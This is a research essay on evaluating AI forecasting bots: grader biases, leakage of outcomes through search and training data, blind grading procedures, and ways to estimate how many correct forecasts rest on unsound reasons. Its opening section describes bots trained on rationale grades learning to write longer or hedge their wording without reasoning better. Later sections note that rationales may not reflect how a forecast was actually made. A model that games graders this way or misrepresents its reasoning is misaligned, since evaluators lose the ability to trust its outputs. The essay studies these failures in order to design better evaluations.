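These errors matter more if developers train on the grades. Suppose a bot writes eight rationales for each question, and its developers train it to imitate the one with the highest grade. The highest of eight grades will average about 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If grades are related to length and accuracy as they were in ACE, the chosen rationales will be about 0.9 standard deviations longer than usual, but their forecasts will be only 0.1 standard deviations more accurate, so the bot will mostly learn to write more.

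A better grader would slow this down but not prevent it. A bot trained on EQM scores could learn to replace "will not" with "probably won't", which avoids the penalty for Extreme Confidence without changing the reasoning. In human rationales, the milder wording may come from a forecaster who has thought about how the forecast could fail. Once training rewards that wording, it is no longer evidence that the forecaster has done so.

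Rewarding accurate probabilities with the Brier score as well wouldn't solve the problem, because neither the score nor the grade would require the rationale to explain the probability. A bot could end up producing accurate forecasts and excellent rationales that have no connection to each other.

No published experiment seems to have trained a forecasting bot on grades for its rationales and checked what happened to its reasoning. The closest evidence comes from human forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, where grading on CHAMPS KNOW changed their rationales without clearly improving their accuracy. For language models, *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* cites research showing that reward models, which score responses during training, give higher scores to longer ones. Training can therefore push models towards longer responses, but how this affects forecasting rationales is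 still a guess.

Developers who train on a grade should evaluate the result with a different measure. For example, they could remove a source that a rationale cites, rerun the forecast, and check whether it changes more often after training than before. If the grades rise but the forecasts don't change more often, the bot has probably just learned to write what the grader rewards.

### A blind grading procedure

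The following procedure tries to prevent each of these errors. Nobody has tested it as a whole.

**Graders should score rationales before the question resolves.** Even if the prompt omits the outcome, an LLM judge may have learned it in training and a human grader may have read it in the news. If the question has already resolved, the researcher should at least use an LLM judge whose training data ends before the resolution date.

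Graders should not see who wrote a rationale or any earlier grades it received. *BiasScope* lists cases in which judges assess identical content differently when it carries a well-known model's name. The human check in *LLM-as-a-Prophet* followed this rule.

A grader needs the forecaster's probability to decide whether the reasons support it, but seeing it first could anchor the grader's judgement. The grader should read the rationale, write down the probability it seems to justify, and only then see the forecaster's. If the rationale seems to justify 15% and the forecaster said 60%, either the written reasoning is incomplete or the forecaster didn't get the number from it.

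**Graders should check the facts separately, with sources.** *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* (2026) asked three LLM judges whether the reasons in explanations of denied requests were true. The judges gave 84% to 89% of the explanations a 4 or 5 out of 5. They would have ranked a correct explanation above an incorrect one only 56% to 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

Access to the evidence can matter more than the choice of judge. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) reports that, on one benchmark, the best judge without the source documents had a balanced accuracy of 59%, while the worst judge with the documents had 78%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the success rates on acceptable and faulty texts, so guessing gives 50%. When the text explains a forecast, the judge should be given only sources that were available on the day the forecast was made.

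Each question should also go in its own prompt, because an earlier question can make a judge look more skilled than it is. When *Right Reason, Wrong Advice* asked one judge about quality separately, instead of right after a related question, the judge's score for telling good explanations from bad fell from 0.94 to 0.89, where 0.5 is guessing.

Before choosing each score, the grader should quote the passages that justify it. Anyone who disagrees can then check those passages.

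Researchers can adjust for length by using a regression to estimate the part of a grade that the rationale's length alone predicts, then subtracting it. *How Reliable is Multilingual LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) cites a method of this kind for LLM judges. In the ACE data, the published figures imply that controlling for length would raise the correlation between human ratings and accuracy from 0.07 to about 0.11, which is still weak. The adjustment can also penalise a forecaster who needed the extra words, so it's best to report both the raw and adjusted grades.

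At least two graders should score the same rationales independently, and the report should give kappa as well as the raw percentage of agreement. The sample has to be large enough to estimate agreement reliably. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026) compared LLM judges with a legal expert on 30 documents and found the estimates of agreement too uncertain to rely on. *LLJ Cards* (2026) offers a standard format for reporting how an LLM judge was used, including its limitations and the possible consequences of a misleading evaluation.

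Graders can agree because they share a bias, as the ACE raters did about length. To test whether graders are right, a researcher can plant known faults in copies of rationales that experts have already checked, then mix those copies in with the rest. The table shows some edits to the 10% rationale from September 2025.

| Edit | What should happen to the grade |
|---|---|
| Change "six times since 1958" to "sixteen times" | Fall |
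| Add that Article 12 still bars a dissolution | Fall |
| Mention Prime Minister Lecornu, who had not yet taken office | Fall |
| Keep the text and change the forecast to 60% | Fall |
| Repeat the same points in two more sentences | Not rise |
| Add a respected commentator's name without any new evidence | Stay the same |

No grader should see two versions of the same rationale, because comparing them would reveal the edit. If a grader catches 40 of 50 planted faults, the detection rate is 80%, with a margin of error of about 11 points. The rate for real errors is probably lower, since planted errors may be easier to spot than those a forecaster made. The researcher also needs to know how often the grader finds faults in the unedited rationales. The researcher can then use both rates to correct a count of bad rationales for the grader's mistakes.

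## Estimating how often correct forecasts rest on bad reasons

To count the correct forecasts that rest on bad reasons, a researcher must first decide what counts as correct. A forecast on a yes-or-no question usually counts as correct if it gave more than a 50% probability to what happened. By that rule, 10% and 45% were both correct answers to the French question of September 2025, and a forecaster could have reached either number in ways that deserve no credit.

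### Six routes to an undeserved correct forecast

| Route | How it could produce a correct forecast on the French question | What a reader of the rationale could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Chance | The forecaster guesses, and the guess falls below 50% | Reasons too thin to support the number |
| Memorised outcome | The model's training data includes news from after the deadline | Usually nothing |
| Leaked search result | An old page has a sidebar with later headlines | A fact from after the forecast date, if the rationale mentions one |
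| Copied market price | The model finds a price of 10% and repeats it | Usually nothing |
| False fact that happens not to matter | Article 12 no longer bars a dissolution, but Macron doesn't want one anyway | The false fact, if the reader checks it |
| Errors that cancel | The forecaster overrates one risk and underrates another | Each error, if the reader checks the steps separately |

Errors in a forecaster's reasoning can cancel exactly. In an earlier example, the overall chance of a dissolution was 15%, based on a 50% chance that the government would fall, a 25% chance of a dissolution if it did, and a 5% chance if it didn't. A forecaster who wrongly put the first two numbers at 80% and 17.5% would also get 15%, since 0.8 × 0.175 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.15.

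One lucky guess can also make dozens of forecasts correct. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) describes someone in 2023 forecasting American politics in 2025. If the forecaster assumes that one party will win the presidency and answers every question accordingly, they have about an even chance of an excellent score.

A careful reader with access to sources can catch false facts and errors that cancel out, because they appear in the rationale. When a forecast comes from a memorised outcome, a leak or a copied price, the rationale is usually sound but doesn't describe how the forecast was made, so a count based on reading rationales will miss most of these cases.

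A model can copy a crowd's reasons as well as its probability. Paleka and colleagues give the example of a question on the prediction site Manifold about whether AI would win a medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, where people had been betting and explaining their bets since May 2023. Market prices also influence models that can see them. When Tao, Li and Fan (2026), in *ForecastGym*, showed market prices to Gemini 3.8 Flash, its disagreement with the market shrank by about half and its Brier score improved by 0.018.

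### How the answer leaks into a test

Most of these problems are worst in retrospective tests, where researchers ask a model about past events and try to limit it to what people knew at the time. The 2026 survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* distinguishes leakage through the information a model receives from leakage through what it learned in training.

To limit leakage through training, researchers often exclude questions from before a model's stated cutoff, as Chi and colleagues did, but a model may know about events after that date. Paleka and colleagues asked a version of GPT-4o with a stated cutoff of October 2023 when Joe Biden had met Xi Jinping that year. It answered that there was no public record of a meeting, but when they told it that its cutoff was November, it gave the correct date, 15 November. It may have guessed, since the press was already discussing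 a November meeting in October. They recommend using the model's release date as a safer limit.

*Reading or Remembering?* (2026), a paper on models that read central-bank statements, describes a more direct check. The researcher gives the model only a date and asks about an outcome it could have learned only from later text. For the French question, the researcher might ask who was prime minister on 1 November 2025. A correct answer could still be a good guess, so the researcher also compares versions of the model trained up to different dates.

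Search is another large source of leaks. In *Temporal Leakage in Search-Engine Date-Filtered Web Retrieval*, El Lahib, Xia and colleagues (2026) used Google's date filter to look for pages from before each of 393 resolved Metaculus questions opened. They retrieved about 100 pages per question and had a language model grade each page for leaks of later information. For 71% of the questions, at least one page contained a major leak, and for 41%, at least one page gave the answer outright. The figures for DuckDuckGo were higher, at 81% and 55%.

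The leaks came from several places. A missile database first published in 2017 had entries up to 2023. A 2016 article listed related stories, including one about a North Korean launch in December 2023. On a question about war between the United States and Iran by 2024, the search returned a timeline of the conflict up to 2025 that mentioned no war. That last kind of leak would be very hard to spot in a rationale, because an honest forecaster might also write "there is no sign of war."

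El Lahib and colleagues tested an open OpenAI model on 93 questions for which a page gave away the answer. Its average Brier score was 0.24 with leak-free pages and 0.11 with the pages that leaked most. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time when a page reveals the answer and 60% of the time otherwise. If 41% of questions have such a page, about half of the model's correct forecasts will be on those questions. It would have got many of them right without the leak, but readers can't tell which ones from the rationale.

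To keep outcomes out of the search results, Tao and colleagues recorded them every two days while their questions were still open. After 60 of the questions had resolved, they repeated the searches with date filters. The new results made the outcome nearly explicit for 43% to 92% of the questions, depending on the search service. With results from Tavily, one of the services, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 0.224 on the recorded searches and 0.137 on the later ones.

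A single leaked page can reverse a political forecast. *LEAF* (2026) gives the example of a question about which leader would be the first to leave office by the end of 2025. The forecast was dated June, but the search returned an article from September. The model's probability was 92% with the article and 0% without it.

Even genuine data can leak later information into a forecast, because agencies revise their figures. *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts* (2026) compares a retrospective Google model, which used revised data, with forecasts that the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had combined in real time. The nine cases with the largest revisions, out of 1,430, accounted for 20% of the Google model's reported advantage. A rationale about an election could similarly cite a growth figure that is correct today but that nobody had when the forecast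 was supposedly made. A fact-checker would need the figure as first published to notice the leak.

Sometimes a model can deduce the answer from the question itself. If someone in 2025 tests a model on whether Queen Elizabeth will live to be 100, the answer must be No, because the tester already knows the outcome and she would not have turned 100 until 2026. Paleka and colleagues found that at least 3.8% of the questions in one dataset, and at least 10% in another, allowed this sort of deduction.

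### From all forecasts to the correct ones

Suppose a researcher has removed the leaks, and half of the remaining forecasts are soundly reasoned. Of the sound forecasts, 80% are correct. Of the unsound ones, 60% are correct. For every 100 forecasts, that gives:

| | Correct | Incorrect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Unsound | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| **Total** | **70** | **30** | **100** |

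Of the 70 correct forecasts, 30 are unsound, or 43%. More generally, if *u* is the share of all forecasts that are unsound, *a* is the accuracy of the sound ones and *b* the accuracy of the unsound ones,

unsound share of correct forecasts = *ub* ÷ (*ub* + (1 − *u*)*a*)

If only 20% of all forecasts were unsound, the share of correct forecasts that are unsound would fall from 43% to 16%. That share also depends heavily on how often bad reasoning gives the right answer. On easy questions, where nearly everyone correctly bets on the status quo, sound forecasts might be right 95% of the time and unsound ones 90%. If half of all forecasts are unsound, 49% of the correct ones will be too, so being right on such questions is almost no evidence of good reasoning.

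The overall accuracy of 70% doesn't show any of this, since forecasters who always reason soundly could also be right 70% of the time on harder questions. Brier scores don't show it either. *Approximate Recall, Approximate Forecasts* (2026) points out that a cautious model and one that makes confident forecasts from inaccurate memories of past events can have similar scores. Someone has to grade the reasoning to find *u*.

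### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

Suppose a grader reads the rationales for 100 correct forecasts and flags 24 as unsound. Tests with planted faults have shown that the grader flags 80% of bad rationales (its *sensitivity*) and passes 90% of good ones (its *specificity*). The true rate is then

(flagged rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1) = (0.24 + 0.90 − 1) ÷ (0.80 + 0.90 − 1) = 0.20

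If a grader reviews 20 bad rationales and 80 good ones, and flags 16 of the bad ones and 8 of the good ones, then a third of its 24 flags are false alarms.

The corrected estimate depends on accurate measurements of the grader's sensitivity and specificity. If the researcher measured specificity on 50 good rationales, the 90% figure has a margin of error of about 8 points. That error alone means the true rate of bad rationales could be anywhere from 10% to 28%. A similar error in sensitivity matters less here because there are far more good rationales than bad ones. The correction is useless with a poor grader. In a study of physics solutions, one model flagged 97% of the faulty solutions but also 92% of the good ones. At those rates, a one-point change in the share flagged would move the estimate by about 20 points.

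That study, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues' *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), also shows why sensitivity has to be measured on *correct* answers. Eight language models checked step-by-step solutions for errors. The published figures imply that, without knowing the right answer, they caught about 65% of the faulty solutions that reached a wrong answer but only 52% of those that reached the right one. When shown the right answer, they caught about 95% of the first group and 44% of the second, though the drop in the second group could be due to chance.

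In the example above, if sensitivity were 50% instead of 80%, the estimated rate of bad rationales would rise from 20% to 35%. A researcher who measured sensitivity on a mixture of correct and incorrect forecasts could therefore badly underestimate how often correct forecasts rest on bad reasons.

Researchers can create test material by asking a model for correct answers with deliberately wrong explanations and telling it not to hint that anything is wrong, as *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) does. For forecasts, they could ask for rationales that support a reasonable probability with a false fact or a bad inference.

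### Flawed reasoning behind correct answers in other tasks

Researchers have measured how often correct answers in mathematics, science and general knowledge come with flawed reasoning. Their results range from 1% to 69%, largely because the researchers counted different things.

In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons*, Advani (2026) tested three small models on mathematical word problems, science questions and questions that require combining several facts. Three LLM judges scored each reasoning step 1 if it was correct, 0.5 if partly flawed and 0 if wrong. Advani called the reasoning flawed if the average score was below 0.8. Depending on the model, 50% to 69% of correct answers had flawed reasoning. In one illustration, a model calculates 15% of 80 by multiplying 80 by 0.2 instead of 0.15, then gives the product as 12 instead of 16. The answer is correct because the two errors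 cancel.

The average doesn't account for how much a wrong step matters. One wrong step in a four-step solution gives 0.75, which counts as flawed even if the step didn't affect the answer, while one in a ten-step solution gives 0.9, which passes even if the rest of the solution depends on that step. Advani also doesn't correct the rates for the judges' mistakes.

Yeadon and colleagues gave difficult physics questions to much stronger models: GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Physicists and language models looked for the first false statement in each of 237 solutions, and the lead author settled disagreements. Of the 154 solutions with a correct answer, 24 contained an error. In eight of these, the model abandoned the attempt containing the error or later repaired the error. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a calculation slip that didn't change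 the answer.

Only two of the 24 lacked a valid argument for their answer. One question asked, in part, whether a resonance frequency of a violin goes up or down when the player attaches a mute to the bridge. The model answered "down" because the amplitude falls. The frequency does fall, but for a different reason.

Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Jury*, had four open models examine 1,920 solutions to competition mathematics problems and agree on a list of defects. One model, Nemotron 3 Super, wrote all the solutions. Correct solutions averaged 0.17 fatal defects, and wrong ones averaged 2.31. The four models found at least one defect they rated worse than neutral in 505 of the 1,536 correct solutions.

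Some of those 505 are probably false alarms, since the solutions averaged about 154 steps and the jury could wrongly flag any of them. If it wrongly flagged one step in 400, and these mistakes were independent, it would report a defect in 32% of perfect solutions. Wang and colleagues warn against treating the jury's verdicts as ground truth.

| Study | What counts as flawed | Share of correct answers |
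|---|---|---|
| Advani | Average step score below 0.8 | 50–69%, depending on the model |
| Wang and colleagues | Any defect more than neutral | 33% |
| Wang and colleagues | A fatal defect | At most about 17% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | Any false statement | 16% |
| Yeadon and colleagues | No valid argument for the answer | 1% |

The 17% is a maximum because some solutions may contain several fatal defects. The same 154 solutions in Yeadon and colleagues' study give either 16% or 1%, depending on the definition. The models and tasks differ too, so the table can't show how much of Advani's higher rate comes from using smaller models.

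### Why these rates don't apply to forecasts

None of these tasks resembles political forecasting closely enough to supply the missing rate. The biggest difference is that bad reasoning can more easily lead to a correct forecast, because a guess on a yes-or-no question will often be right. Yeadon and colleagues deliberately left out multiple-choice questions to make lucky guesses less likely, and the mathematics problems have whole-number answers, which are harder to guess. Suppose again that half of all answers are unsound and that 80% of the sound ones are correct. If bad reasoning gives the right answer 5% of the time, 6% of correct answers will be unsound. If it gives the right answer 60% of the time, 43% will be.

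Good reasoning also means something different in forecasting than in mathematics. A valid mathematical derivation guarantees the right answer, and an expert can point to the faulty step in an invalid one. A sound forecast can still turn out wrong, and two competent forecasters can disagree about whether the evidence supports 15% or 30%. Graders would probably disagree more often about the reasoning behind forecasts than about mathematical derivations.

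No published study appears to estimate the share of correct AI forecasts that rest on bad reasons. Chi and colleagues come closest by comparing the sources and events behind correct and incorrect forecasts. But they report averages for each group, and a low score on either measure doesn't mean a forecast was unsound.

Tao and colleagues looked for the causes of individual errors, but only where the models' forecasts were clearly worse than the market's. They attributed nearly three times as much of the gap to missing public information as to misread evidence. In one misreading, every model had read that the Panama Canal could handle at most 226 ships in a week. The question required more than 225, yet three models gave probabilities between 43% and 60%, while the market gave 6%. Nobody has examined the successful forecasts in the same way to see how many contain similar mistakes.

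### A study that would give an estimate

The researcher should use questions that are still open, record the search results each model receives, and hide market prices. These steps remove most leaks and copying before anyone reads a rationale. Graders should then follow the blind procedure described earlier.

The study needs a definition of unsound that ignores harmless errors. One option is to call a rationale unsound if correcting its errors would move the probability it supports by more than 10 percentage points, or leave the probability without support. The wrong date for Bayrou's confidence vote probably wouldn't make a rationale unsound. The claim that Article 12 still barred a dissolution would, because the rationale contained no other reason for its 10% forecast.

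After the questions resolve, the researcher separates the correct forecasts from the incorrect ones and adjusts the share flagged as unsound in each group, using the grader's error rates for that group. In the example with 100 forecasts, 43% of the correct forecasts and 67% of the incorrect ones had unsound reasons. If the study found no difference between the groups, either the faults didn't affect accuracy or the graders were flagging something other than those faults.

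The sample would have to be large. With 400 correct forecasts on unrelated questions and 24% of them flagged, the corrected rate of 20% would have a margin of error of about 6 points, even if the grader's error rates were known exactly. A model that is right 70% of the time would have to answer about 570 questions to produce 400 correct forecasts, roughly four times as many questions as Tao and colleagues scored in their first batch. Having four models answer the same 143 questions wouldn't be as good, because they may all be right for the same bad reason.

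### Matched questions on which the shortcut fails

A researcher can also test for a suspected shortcut without relying on a grader's judgement by pairing each question with a similar one on which the shortcut gives the wrong answer.

| Suspected shortcut | Matched question | What exposes the shortcut |
|---|---|---|
| Assuming that a legal bar is still in force | The same crisis, with the last snap election 10 months ago instead of 14 | The probability stays the same |
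| Always betting on the status quo | A similar question with strong reasons to expect change, such as Takaichi's decision in January 2026 | The probability stays low |
| Copying the market price | The same question with a false price | The probability follows the price, and the rationale doesn't mention it |
| Remembering the outcome | A similar question that opened after the model's release | Accuracy drops sharply across many pairs |

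Paleka and colleagues describe existing datasets of question pairs with opposite answers, in which a language model writes questions from news reports, then changes details to produce versions that resolve the other way. News reports mostly cover things that happened, so without the altered versions a forecaster could do well by always answering Yes. But the resulting questions can be oddly specific, such as whether someone would find a body in a trash can on a particular block in Detroit. Simple classifiers still got more than 80% of the questions in one such dataset right, so the wording evidently gave away many of the answers.

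Matched questions can also produce an estimate. Suppose models that were right on the original questions are right on 65% of the matched ones. In separate tests, forecasters known to reason soundly are right on 80% of the matched questions, and models instructed to use the shortcut are right on 30%. If *s* is the share of the original correct forecasts that relied on the shortcut, then

0.8(1 − *s*) + 0.3*s* = 0.65

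so *s* is 30%. This assumes that the models reason the same way on both questions in a pair, and that a model told to use a shortcut behaves like one that does so on its own. It also covers only one shortcut at a time. A forecaster who correctly notices that the legal bar has lapsed may still be copying the market price.
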